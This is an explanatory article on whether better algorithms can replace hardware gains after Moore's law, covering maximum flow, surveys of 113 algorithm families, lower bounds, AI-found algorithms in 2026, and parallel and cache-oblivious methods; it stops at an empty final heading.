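# Charles Leiserson on algorithms as a source of computing gains after Moore's law

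## What the 2020 paper says about algorithms, and its maximum-flow example

Charles Leiserson is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Many students know him through an algorithms textbook, which he said on the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast has sold a million copies over more than 30 years.

In June 2020, Leiserson published an article in *Science* on how computers can keep getting faster, written with Neil Thompson, Joel Emer, Bradley Kuszmaul, Butler Lampson, Daniel Sanchez and Tao Schardl. *There's plenty of room at the Top* argues that silicon transistors cannot get much smaller, and that the most promising place to look for further gains is in software, algorithms and hardware architecture.

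Transistors are the switches that make up a processor. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of them on a chip would grow exponentially. The number doubled roughly every two years for about half a century, a trend known as Moore's law. For a long time smaller transistors also switched faster, so an old program ran faster on a new chip with no effort from its programmer. Transistors are now close to a physical limit on how small they can get. According to *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, a summary from Leiserson's own laboratory, MIT CSAIL, 1,000 of today's transistors laid end to end would be no wider than a human hair.

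Leiserson and colleagues use "Bottom" for the technologies that delivered Moore's law (semiconductor physics and chip fabrication) and "Top" for software, algorithms and hardware architecture. The paper's title reverses that of physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 address, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". Conte (2020) explains in *SCIENCE Article on Driving Computer Performance After Moore's Law* that Feynman anticipated the gains from miniaturization in that address.

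### What it means for an algorithm to improve

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. It improves when someone finds a way to solve the same problem in fewer steps. Computer scientists express the number of steps as a function of the input size, n, and call this function the algorithm's running time.

Suppose a program must check whether a list of n names contains a duplicate. One method compares every name with every other, which takes about n²/2 comparisons. Another sorts the list alphabetically, which takes about n log n comparisons, and then checks each name against its neighbor. On 1,000 names, the first method needs about 500,000 comparisons and the second about 10,000, a 50-fold gain. On a million names, the gain is about 25,000-fold. If processor speed doubled every two years, a gain that large would take roughly 29 years.

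A faster chip speeds up a program by the same factor whatever the size of its input, but a better algorithm helps more as the input grows. How much faster algorithms have become therefore depends on the input size chosen for the comparison.

Theorists usually drop constant factors and write n² where the exact count is n²/2. This makes algorithms easy to compare on very large inputs, but it can mislead on ordinary ones. An algorithm with the better formula may have such a large dropped constant that it is slower on every input that comes up in practice.

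### The argument about algorithms

In their 2020 article, Leiserson and his colleagues point out that better algorithms have already contributed a great deal to computing performance, and they expect further gains. They expect gains at the Top to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and to run into diminishing returns, so they do not predict a new Moore's law.

Progress in algorithms is uneven because a faster algorithm for a given problem arrives when somebody has the idea, which may be next year or in thirty years, whereas a chipmaker could plan for the next generation of transistors. Algorithms also face diminishing returns. According to MIT CSAIL, speed-ups at the Top may be dramatic at first, but later improvements are smaller and take a lot of effort. Another cause is mathematical, since many problems require a minimum number of steps. An algorithm that must look at each of n input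 items needs at least n steps, so once somebody has found a method that takes about n steps, only the constant factors can be improved.

If progress on any one problem comes in bursts and then tapers off, the largest benefits should come from areas that researchers have explored little. "There's Plenty of Room at the Top" identifies two such areas. The first is new problem domains, such as machine learning. The second is new machine models, the simplified computers that theorists use to measure how much work an algorithm takes. The traditional model performs one operation at a time, as processors once did. Modern processors perform many at once, so an algorithm that looks optimal on the old model may use them badly.

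MIT CSAIL lists three recommendations for algorithms: explore new problem areas, address how algorithms scale, and tailor algorithms to take better advantage of modern hardware. Scaling here means how running time grows as inputs become very large. An algorithm that takes n² steps may be fast enough for a thousand items but far too slow for a billion.

The inference from "old problems dry up" to "look at new ones" has a weak point. It assumes that algorithms for old problems are already close to the best possible, or at least to the best that people can discover. A long pause in progress is poor evidence of either. The history of maximum flow, the paper's example, bears directly on this.

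### The maximum-flow problem

The maximum-flow problem is to find how much of something can travel through a network from one point to another. Teng's *Maximum Flow through a Network* traces it to the 1950s, when Ted Harris, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, and General Frank Ross, a former chief of the US Army's Transportation Corps in Europe, formulated it while studying rail transport. It has since been used in image processing, DNA sequence alignment and circuit design, and, according to MIT News, in scheduling and logistics.

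The input is a set of V points and E one-way links. Each link has a capacity. One point is the source and another is the sink. In a valid flow, no link carries more than its capacity, and as much flows out of each point as flows in, except at the source and the sink. The task is to find the valid flow that delivers the most to the sink.

The oldest approach, which Ford and Fulkerson developed in the mid-1950s, finds a path with spare capacity, sends as much flow along it as will fit, and repeats. An early choice of path can block a better one. Take a source s, a sink t, and two points a and b between them. Links of capacity one run from s to a, from s to b, from a to b, from a to t and from b to t. If the first path is s–a–b–t, it carries one unit and no forward path with spare capacity remains, although the network can carry two units. The algorithm therefore also allows a later path to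 cancel earlier flow by running backwards along a link that is already in use. The path s–b–a–t cancels the flow from a to b and raises the total to two.

Each search for a path takes about E steps and adds at least one unit of flow, so the running time is at most about E times the maximum flow, which is slow when capacities are in the millions. Edmonds and Karp removed the dependence on capacities by always taking the shortest available path, which gave a bound of VE², where V is the number of points. Goldberg and Tarjan's "push-relabel" method of the 1980s gives each point a label, or level, that tracks its distance from the sink. Flow moves only to a point one level lower, and a point that cannot send its flow on moves up a level. Levels only rise, so with V points and about V levels, there are at most about V² relabelings. Rechecking the links at each relabeled point brings the total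 work of relabeling to about VE.

The dates and running times in the table below come from *Combinatorial Maximum Flow via Weighted Push-Relabel on Shortcut Graphs*, a conference talk by Blikstad, Bernstein and colleagues (2025). The last two columns show the result of each formula for two illustrative networks, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors such as logarithms.

| Year | Algorithm | Running time | 1,000 points, 10,000 links | 1 million points, 10 million links |
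|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Edmonds and Karp | VE² | 10¹¹ | 10²⁰ |
| 1970 | Dinic | V²E | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁹ |
| 1978 | Malhotra, Kumar and Maheshwari | V³ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ |
| 1983 | Dinic's method with dynamic trees | VE | 10⁷ | 10¹³ |
| 1998 | Goldberg and Rao | the smaller of E√E and EV^(2/3) | 10⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2014 | Lee and Sidford | E√V | 3 × 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| 2020 | two teams | E + V√V | 4 × 10⁴ | 10⁹ |
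| 2022 | Chen and colleagues | E | 10⁴ | 10⁷ |

According to the 2020 article, since the late 1970s better algorithms have sped up maximum flow nearly as much as better hardware has. David Mytton, who writes about sustainable computing, summarizes the article in *Paper notes* as arguing that gains from algorithms can match those from hardware.

Going by the table, the claim seems reasonable but depends heavily on the size of the network. Doubling hardware speed every two years from 1978 to 2020 multiplies it by about two million. The formulas improve by a factor of about 24,000 on the smaller network, far less than hardware, and by about a billion on the larger one, far more than hardware. The factors calculated from the formulas are not measured speed-ups, because the formulas are guarantees for the worst possible network and real programs often finish in far fewer steps.

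The maximum-flow example is enough to prove that algorithms can rival half a century of chipmaking, and it illustrates how progress is spaced over time. It cannot give the average gain across problems, and maximum flow is unlikely to be typical, since Teng describes network flow as a magnet that has drawn generations of researchers. Algorithms for less-studied problems may have improved less, or may have more improvements left to find. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) raises the same objection to an earlier and bolder claim. In 2010, advisers to the US president wrote that in many areas algorithms had "vastly exceeded" processors as a source of performance gains, but their evidence came from linear solvers alone.

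### Maximum flow after 2020

Two years after the *Science* article, Chen, Kyng and four colleagues presented a maximum-flow algorithm whose running time is almost proportional to the number of links. *Almost-Linear-Time Algorithms for Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow* (2023) gives the running time as m^(1+o(1)), where m is the number of links and the o(1) term shrinks toward zero as the network grows. The algorithm also solves the harder problem of finding the cheapest flow when each link has a price.

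The work that led to this result began outside the early combinatorial tradition, whose methods worked directly on paths and links. Chen and colleagues note that the best bounds from that tradition stood for decades. Progress resumed when Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng found very fast ways to compute electrical flows, the currents that would run through a network of resistors. Samuel Daitch and Spielman then showed how to solve a flow problem as a sequence of electrical ones. They used an interior point method, a technique from continuous optimization that starts with a rough solution and improves it in many small steps.

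Most researchers who followed tried to keep the number of moves low, and each move took a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues' method instead makes roughly as many moves as the network has links, each of which only reroutes flow around one cycle. At each move, the method looks for the cycle that offers the greatest improvement relative to its length. To find it quickly, the method maintains a collection of spanning trees, which connect every point without forming loops. Adding a single link to such a tree creates exactly one cycle, and with well-chosen trees one of these cycles is nearly as good as the best in the whole network. Each move changes the conditions slightly, and a data structure repairs the trees instead of rebuilding them. The average move therefore takes very little computation, and the total stays close to m.

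This is close to the theoretical limit, since an algorithm has to read all m links. The algorithm had little practical effect at first. Teng, whose work helped start this line of research, wrote in a commentary published alongside the paper that the algorithm needs to be simplified and improved before it suits real-world use.

Others went back to combinatorial methods, which Blikstad and colleagues describe as simple and good in practice. In 2024 four of these five researchers reached a running time of n^(2+o(1)) on a network of n points. That is almost linear for a dense network, which has close to n² links. Their method is a version of push-relabel that assigns each link a length and handles long links less often than short ones. It is fast if the flow can travel along short paths, but the lengths that guarantee this were laborious to construct. The 2025 version adds artificial shortcuts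 to well-connected parts of the network to create short paths. This cut the proof from about 100 pages to about 40 and gave a running time of n² log¹⁹ n.

The researchers also wrote a full implementation. On a laptop, it solved a network of two points in well under a second. They joked in their talk that it was still running on a network of three. With parameters slightly less strict than the proof requires, it handled about 50 points and 1,000 links in one second.

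The factor log¹⁹ n explains much of this. For a network of 1,000 points, with logarithms to base 2, it is about 10¹⁹. Going by the formulas alone, the 2025 algorithm would overtake the V³ method of 1978 only on networks of more than about 10⁴⁰ points, which nobody will ever be able to store. Blikstad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They describe a progression from theoretically possible to implementable to practical, and their result is at the second stage.

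The 2022 jump fits very well with the phrase "uneven and sporadic", which Leiserson and colleagues had used two years earlier. On the larger network in the table, the gain was threefold in the sixteen years after 1998 and a hundredfold in the two years after 2020.

Diminishing returns are harder to judge. In 2010 the running time for maximum flow could still be improved by a large factor, though someone looking at the record then might have concluded that the problem was nearly exhausted. The theoretical running time had stalled well above the floor, then fell most of the remaining distance in a few years, after ideas arrived from another branch of mathematics. It has now nearly reached the floor, so there cannot be another jump of that kind for this problem. The prediction of an eventual end holds, but the episode weakens the advice to look elsewhere, because in 2020 one of the most heavily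 studied problems in the field still had a large theoretical gain left in it. How much that matters depends on whether someone can turn the gain into usable programs, and the implementation of 2025 was a long way from that.

### New algorithms against better code

In a guest article in IEEE Spectrum, published the same week as the *Science* paper, Leiserson, Schardl and Thompson acknowledged the opportunities in new algorithms and streamlined hardware. But they wrote that for most companies the most practical way to get more computing performance is software performance engineering, which means making existing software run more efficiently.

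The 2020 *Science* paper gives an example of the waste that comes from reusing code. A programmer who needs a system to recognize a spoken yes or no may adapt an existing program that recognizes thousands of words, which saves effort but wastes computation. If each such shortcut is 80 percent as efficient as a purpose-built solution, a program that combines twenty of them is roughly 100 times slower than it could be. Removing that waste takes skill and time, but no new discoveries. In the paper's demonstration, rewriting the code for one matrix multiplication cut its running time from about six hours to under half a second.

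Mytton's doubts support the same conclusion. He says algorithms matter a great deal in operating systems, search and route-finding, but asks how many of the algorithms that computer scientists publish ever reach the applications most programmers write. The history of maximum flow since 2022 suggests that his question is reasonable. In 2023, a company with a slow scheduling system could not have installed the new algorithm, but it could have hired someone to profile its code.

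The three authors call the speed-ups from performance engineering "sporadic, uneven, and unpredictable", nearly the same words that the *Science* paper applies to the Top as a whole. They warn that a company may not learn how much it has gained until its programmers have done the work. Companies with enormous data centers, such as Google and Amazon, are best placed to take that risk, because even a small improvement in software saves them a great deal of money.

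## How uneven progress is across many problems

Much of the early evidence on the speed of algorithmic progress came from a few chosen problems. The 2010 report in which the US president's advisers ranked algorithms above processors relied on linear programming, the problem of choosing the best values for many quantities within fixed limits. A factory manager might use it to decide how much of each product to make with the labor and materials at hand. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, quote the report's figures, which came from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. One production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

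In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) studied algorithms for logic puzzles, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, industrial planning and machine learning. In these domains, gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Grace thought Grötschel's example was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups".

Examples of algorithmic progress are subject to selection bias, because people who want to show that algorithms matter pick the ones that improved most, and problems with rapid progress attract the attention and benchmarks that make them easy to cite. Grace's data on Boolean satisfiability, the task of deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true, show how much selection can matter. In regular competitions, programs for this task became 5 to 15 percent faster a year.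 Surveys that picked their test problems afterwards found much faster progress.

Grace also found fairly smooth improvement from year to year, whereas Leiserson and his co-authors describe "sporadic" progress. Both can be right because Grace mostly followed working programs, to which developers add many small refinements, while the 2020 paper followed running-time formulas, which change only when somebody proves a new result. Someone who uses planning software may see steady gains even if the formulas stay the same for a decade.

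### A survey of 113 algorithm families

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, both at MIT, used textbooks to choose the problems for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, trying not to favor those whose algorithms had improved most. They examined courses at 20 leading computer science departments and chose 11 subfields that many of them teach. For each subfield, they took one prominent textbook per decade since the 1960s. This gave 57 books, because newer subfields such as bioinformatics had none in the early decades. They included a problem if a textbook author treated it as important and at least one research paper addressed it directly. Algorithms that solve the same problem form a family. Sherry and Thompson used more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 families, which contain about eight algorithms each.

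A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered the running-time formula for the worst possible input. The count included only exact algorithms, which guarantee the correct or best answer. It excluded gains from spreading the same work over several processors or using less memory. The average algorithm family has had only 1.44 such improvements since its first algorithm.

To compare families of different ages, Sherry and Thompson converted each family's total gain into an annual rate:

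annual rate = (old steps / new steps)^(1/years) − 1

Suppose the best algorithm for a problem goes from n² steps to n log n over 20 years. With 1,000 items, the number of steps falls about 100-fold, a compound improvement of about 26 percent a year. With a million items, it falls about 50,000-fold, or about 72 percent a year. Moore's law, as a doubling every two years, is equivalent to about 41 percent a year. The same change in algorithm is therefore slower than hardware improvement for the smaller input and faster for the larger one. These rates are averages, and the whole gain could come from one paper in the twentieth year.

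Sherry and Thompson measured hardware progress from 1978 to 2017 with SPECInt, a standard test of processor performance. In their earlier draft, they put the gain since 1978 at 50,000-fold, or about 32 percent a year. That is somewhat slower than Moore's law, and so easier for algorithms to match.

| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
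| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

In the survey, 30 to 43 percent of algorithm families matched or beat hardware on "moderate-sized" problems, meaning inputs of a million to a billion items. On a thousand items, fewer than one family in five did. The median family overtakes hardware only at about a trillion items.

Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even on large inputs, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. In the fast-improving families, the first algorithm typically took exponential time, where each added item multiplies the work, and a later one took polynomial time, such as n² or n³. With 100 items, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps and n³ is a million, a difference that no foreseeable improvement in chips could make up.

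The formulas leave out constant factors, so Sherry and Thompson checked whether better formulas tend to come with larger constants. They reconstructed fuller step counts for 65 percent of the families and found almost the same gains. This is reassuring for most textbook algorithms, but the families they could not check may well include the most complicated methods, which are the most likely to have large constants. Sherry and Thompson name fast matrix multiplication as one exception to their finding, and the recent maximum-flow algorithms look like another.

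Defining a family also takes judgment. The earlier draft divided the same field into 128 families, but the shares that improved faster than hardware were similar, at 17, 30 and 45 percent for the three problem sizes, so the result does not depend much on how the families are defined.

A more serious issue is that each family counts once, however often computers run it. Sorting, which databases do constantly, has the same weight as the n-queens problem, a puzzle about placing queens on a chessboard. The percentages describe the contents of textbooks, and the share of the world's computing time that has benefited from better algorithms could be much higher or lower.

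Thompson is also a co-author of the 2020 *Science* paper, and Leiserson gave input on the survey, according to its acknowledgments. Algorithm Wiki, the group's public database, lists follow-up surveys of lower bounds, memory use, parallel algorithms and approximation, nearly all with Thompson as co-author or supervisor. These studies build on much the same set of problems, so they would share any bias in it, and their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, the survey found that half the families barely improved, a result that does little to promote algorithms.

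### Why progress stops

About a third of the known algorithm families improved in the 1970s, compared with 7 percent in the 2010s. In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, a master's thesis that Thompson supervised, Liu (2021) tested one possible reason for the decline, that many algorithms are already as good as they can be.

A lower bound is a proven minimum number of steps for solving a problem, and sorting has a well-known one. A list of n names can start in n! different orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1), and a sorting algorithm has to distinguish them all. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Sorting 1,000 names therefore takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. The usual methods need about 10,000, so there is little room for improvement.

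The family of algorithms for matrix-chain multiplication improved enormously and then reached its limit. The task is to find the order of multiplying a series of matrices, or grids of numbers, that takes the least computation. Fifty matrices allow about 5 × 10²⁶ orders, and the obvious method tries them all. An algorithm from 1973 needed about n³ steps for n matrices, and one from 1981 needed about n log n. In the 1990s, two groups of researchers proved that n log n is the minimum.

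Liu collected the best known lower bounds for 113 families and found that in 64 percent of them the best algorithm already matched the bound, apart from constant factors. In another 15 percent, the gap was smaller than a factor of n. Only four families still had room for an improvement as large as going from exponential to polynomial time.

Later sources give different figures for this result. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) repeat the 64 percent in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* Gill (2024) gives 65 percent in *CCC @ AAAS*, a summary of a talk by Jayson Lynch of Thompson's group. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) write "around half" in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, citing both Liu's thesis and an unpublished 2023 paper.

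The difference may come from the treatment of NP-hard problems, such as the traveling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through many cities. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Liu counted these problems as having reached their bound. Of the 82 families with polynomial bounds, 50 were optimal. Those 50, plus the five families that take less than linear time, make up just under half of the 113 families.

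The term "optimal" applies only loosely to the NP-hard group. It means that exponential time looks unavoidable, but exponential algorithms differ enormously in running time. At n = 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ and 1.1ⁿ is about 14,000. Replacing a 2ⁿ algorithm with a 1.1ⁿ algorithm would change what people could compute, even though the problem would stay in Liu's exponential category.

About 15 percent of Liu's lower bounds also depend on unproved assumptions. These include the belief that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms and the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which holds roughly that no method for satisfiability does much better than trying every combination. The standard n² method for counting the edits between two strings of text dates from 1968, and the 2015 proofs that it is optimal assume SETH. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ science discoveries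 in math, computer science and physics* (2026) describes one of the company's October results as "challenging ETH", apparently the weaker exponential time hypothesis. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH would also refute SETH and remove the support for bounds that assume it.

Even with these reservations, Liu's count supports the prediction of diminishing returns better than the maximum-flow example does. Many textbook problems have little room left for improvement, at least with exact algorithms that run one step at a time. Liu also warns that textbook problems are probably unusually well studied, which suggests that other problems have more room for improvement and gives some support to the advice to explore new problem domains.

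### Memory use and approximate answers

An algorithm can also improve by using less memory, which matters because processors often spend more time waiting for data than calculating. Rome and colleagues worked out the memory needs of more than 800 algorithms in 118 families, using a slightly revised version of the earlier list. They counted only working memory, not the memory that holds the input and the answer. In nearly 80 percent of the families, the memory formula had not improved since the first algorithm.

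Some of the stagnation in memory use also reflects early success. In 84 percent of algorithm families, the most memory-efficient algorithm needs no more memory than an amount proportional to the input. Neglect probably plays a part, since only 14 percent of the papers that introduced these algorithms analyzed memory at all. Where memory use did improve, it improved faster than the access speed of memory chips, which has risen by only about 3 percent a year since 2000. In 17 percent of families, programmers must now choose between a faster algorithm and one that needs less memory.

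Accepting a slightly wrong answer allows a larger gain. Li and colleagues surveyed approximation algorithms, which guarantee an answer within a stated error, for the same 118 problems. For the traveling salesman problem, an exact solution for one set of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximation algorithm that finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes.

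Few problems benefit this much from approximation. It has significantly improved the running-time formula for about a fifth of the 118 problems. When Li and colleagues converted the gains into annual rates at particular input sizes, 85 to 90 percent of problems showed no noticeable speed-up. Many problems, such as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, have no useful notion of an almost correct answer.

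The gains that do exist are useful. Between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems have a polynomial-time approximation. The share of all problems solvable in linear time, the speed needed for very large datasets, rises from 35 to 43 percent. But about 15 percent of the approximation algorithms allow errors greater than 10 on large inputs, either as a multiple of the right answer or as an amount added to it.

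Approximation also seems to be at an earlier stage than exact algorithms. In each decade since the 1970s, it has brought improvements to around 8 to 12 percent of the problems, and that share has not declined as it has for exact algorithms. This fits the pattern Leiserson and his co-authors expected, in which an old line of work slows down while a newer one continues.

### Algorithms that AI found in 2026

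In October 2026, an AI model broke two of the longest-standing barriers in the field. They concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, respectively. Decades of work had produced savings too small to lower either exponent, and many researchers had come to assume that neither could be lowered.

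*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm and verified the main results in the proof-checking language Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm.

Earlier work had shown that both problems can be reduced to multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one and finding only certain entries of the result. The known options were to compute the whole product or to compute each wanted entry separately, and neither was fast enough. Claude's algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which breaks the multiplication into a tree of smaller ones. The new algorithm skips every branch not needed for the wanted entries. Each entry draws on many branches, but the entries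 share most of them, so the total work is less than it would take to write out the full product. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success.

The main ingredients were more than 40 years old. As with maximum flow, a long pause had not meant that the problem was exhausted.

The direct gain in speed is tiny. Cutting the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 divides the number of steps by n^0.0005. For a network of a million points, that saves about 0.7 percent of the steps. Halving the steps would require a network of about 10⁶⁰² points. Expressed as an annual rate, as Sherry and Thompson do, the gain since the n³ algorithms of 1962 is about 0.01 percent. These figures ignore the constants, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". They describe the algorithms as potentially impractical in their current form.

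Researchers had used reductions, which turn one problem into another, to argue that many problems were hard, assuming that 3SUM or all-pairs shortest paths was hard. Many of these reductions also work as algorithms, so the new method lowered the exponents in the running times for a long list of problems, including one that biologists use to compare RNA structures. Other problems get no faster algorithm, but the earlier evidence that they are hard no longer holds. Liu's count did not rely on either assumption, so it stands, though the result is a reason for caution about bounds that rest on other unproved assumptions.

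A second result concerned minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the smallest total weight that connect every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, gave an algorithm that makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

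This family has now reached its lower bound. Again, the practical effect is likely to be small, because a randomized algorithm had already reached linear time in the 1990s, and Bernard Chazelle's deterministic method of 2000 came within a factor of five of it on any network that could physically exist.

### Whether AI could change the pace

If progress is sporadic because it depends on somebody having the right idea, a machine that produces ideas could shorten the wait. The weeks after the October result suggest that this has already happened in some places. By October 14, Karingula and Lovett (2026) had worked with a large group of AI agents to develop a simpler version with weaker exponents, presented in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. It cut the explanation of the central method from about 18 pages to 7. By comparison, simplifying the combinatorial maximum-flow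 algorithm took about a year.

On November 17, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different 3SUM algorithm that takes about five pages to explain. The same approach lowered the exponent for versions that ask for five, seven or any larger odd number of values with a given sum. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed these as open only weeks before. One AI discovery can evidently lead to more work in quick succession, including work in which people supply the ideas.

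AI cannot get past a proven lower bound, however. No model will sort 1,000 names with 5,000 comparisons in the worst case. Exact algorithms may still improve in families with a gap between the best algorithm and the best bound, such as the 32 of Liu's 82 polynomial families that were not yet optimal. In some of those, the bound may be too low, and proving a higher one would close the gap without making any program faster.

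AI might make more difference to problems that few people have worked on. A researcher has little reason to spend a year on an obscure scheduling problem, but a company could run a model on it for a day. AI could also help make impractical algorithms usable by simplifying them and reducing their constant factors. Either kind of progress would attract less attention than resolving a famous conjecture but could matter more to people who run software.

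The evidence so far has the same weakness as the linear-programming example of 2010. The successes of 2026 are famous problems that were noticed because the attempts worked, and failed attempts have no comparable record. A better test would be to repeat the family-by-family count for the 2020s and see whether the share of families that improved exceeds the 7 percent of the 2010s.

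## Algorithms for parallel and specialized hardware

The surveys of exact algorithms count steps on the traditional random-access machine model, in which a single processor can reach every item in memory equally quickly. IEEE Computer Society's *Cache-Oblivious Algorithms*, an award note on work by Leiserson and three co-authors, calls this assumption of equal access times "obviously violated" on machines with several levels of cache. A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor that holds recently used data.

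Ordinary computers also stopped fitting the assumption of a single processor. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of an MIT course, dates the change to 2004, when heat kept manufacturers from raising clock speeds. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip and widened the vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once. An old program gains little from either change until somebody adapts it. This is the background to the 2020 paper's advice to tailor algorithms to modern hardware. Doing so requires machine models that account for parallelism and memory.

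### Work and span

In a parallel computation, the work is the total number of operations, and the span is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding up a million numbers takes 999,999 additions in any order. With a running total, each addition needs the result of the one before, so the span is also 999,999. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on, takes 20 rounds, so the span is 20. The two methods are equally fast on one processor, but only the second gets faster with more processors.

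The two quantities give a limit on the running time with P processors:

time ≤ work/P + span

This holds as long as no processor sits idle while an operation is ready to run. All P processors can be busy in at most work/P steps, because each such step completes P operations. In every other step, at least one processor is idle, so the busy ones must be doing everything that is ready, and the longest remaining chain gets one operation shorter. That can happen at most as many times as the span.

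A computation with work of 10⁹ and span of 10⁶ needs at most 10⁷ + 10⁶ = 1.1 × 10⁷ steps on 100 processors, a guaranteed speed-up of about 91 over one processor. On 1,000 processors the guaranteed speed-up is 500. The speed-up can never exceed 1,000, however many processors are used, because the million operations on the longest dependent chain must still run one after another. Leiserson (2009) gives a version of the bound, with a constant factor on the span, for Cilk++, a parallel programming system in which idle processors take tasks from busy ones. The speed-up is close to the number of processors whenever work divided by span is much larger than that number.

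In a survey that Li and colleagues summarize, Tontici found at least one parallel algorithm for more than half of the problems covered. Speed-ups typically ranged from 10- or 100-fold on personal computers to about a million-fold on supercomputers. Parallelism does not reduce the total work, so it does not necessarily lower the cost of running a program. The speed-up also cannot exceed the number of processors, while the gain from a better running-time formula keeps growing with the size of the input. For an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps, a million-fold speed-up raises the largest manageable n by only about 20.

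According to Li and colleagues, progress in parallel algorithms peaked in the 1980s, well before ordinary computers had several cores. That could mean the field was already running out of new ideas when the 2020 paper recommended it, but some researchers see plenty left to do. In *Software Performance Engineering*, Ding, Leiserson and colleagues report on a seminar they organized in August 2025, where Yan Gu named memory use, the overhead of synchronizing processors and the need for simpler algorithms as continuing challenges.

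Two other talks at the seminar gave examples of recent gains. David Bader described a program that searches maps of brain wiring for patterns. It finished complex searches in 38 seconds, compared with more than 16,000 seconds for NetworkX, a widely used Python library. Some of that 420-fold difference probably comes from Python, but the underlying algorithm was also up to 66 times faster than other parallel methods. Rezaul Chowdhury presented algorithms for simulations, such as weather models, that repeatedly update every cell of a grid from its neighbors. The usual method visits all N cells at each of T time steps. For some kinds of update rule, the new algorithms avoid most of those visits. Most of the implementations run significantly faster than the best existing ones.

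### Counting cache misses

Matrix multiplication shows how much the layout of data in memory can affect running time. Each entry of the result combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second, and the obvious program does this with three nested loops. The loops can be nested in six orders, all of which do the same arithmetic. Leiserson timed them on two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The fastest order took 178 seconds and the slowest took 3,057.

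The processor fetches memory in lines of 64 bytes, enough for eight numbers, and the program stores each matrix row by row. A loop that moves along a row uses all eight numbers in a line, but a loop that moves down a column uses only one, and the line may have left the cache before the program needs the other seven. About 1 percent of memory accesses missed the largest cache with the fastest loop order, compared with about 15 percent with the slowest.

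A memory-aware machine model counts cache misses as well as operations, and describes a cache by its capacity M and line length B. When multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a programmer can reduce misses by computing the product one square block at a time. Computing one row of the product, which has 4,096 entries, means reading the entire second matrix and takes about 16.8 million memory accesses in all. A 64 × 64 block also has 4,096 entries but needs only 64 rows of the first matrix and 64 columns of the second, so it takes 528,384 accesses, about 32 times fewer.

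With blocks of side s, multiplying two n × n matrices takes (n/s)³ block multiplications, each fetching about s²/B lines, for a total of about n³/(sB) cache misses. Larger blocks reduce misses until they no longer fit in the cache, at roughly s = √M, so the lowest total is about n³/(B√M).

The drawback is that someone has to find the right block side s for each machine. In Leiserson's tests, the program took 1.74 seconds with blocks of side 32 and 6.74 seconds with blocks of side 4. Most processors have three levels of cache, and course slides from UC Riverside show that blocking for all of them takes three tuning parameters and 12 nested loops. Even carefully chosen values can be wrong when other programs are using part of the cache.

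In 1999 Matteo Frigo, Leiserson, Harald Prokop and Sridhar Ramachandran proposed cache-oblivious algorithms, which avoid this tuning. To multiply two matrices, the algorithm cuts each into quarters, which turns one multiplication into eight of half the size, and then repeats the process on each of those. The pieces eventually fit into the largest cache, and then into the smaller ones. At every cache level, the number of misses is within a constant factor of n³/(B√M), although neither M nor B appears in the program. Another advantage, according to Georgia Tech (2024), is that these algorithms work well on machines that run several programs at once.

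The same recursion works well in parallel. Four of the eight multiplications can run at once, and then the other four, so the span grows only in proportion to n. For n = 4,096, work divided by span is about 17 million, far more than the number of cores in any ordinary computer.

### Where a 53,000-fold speed-up came from

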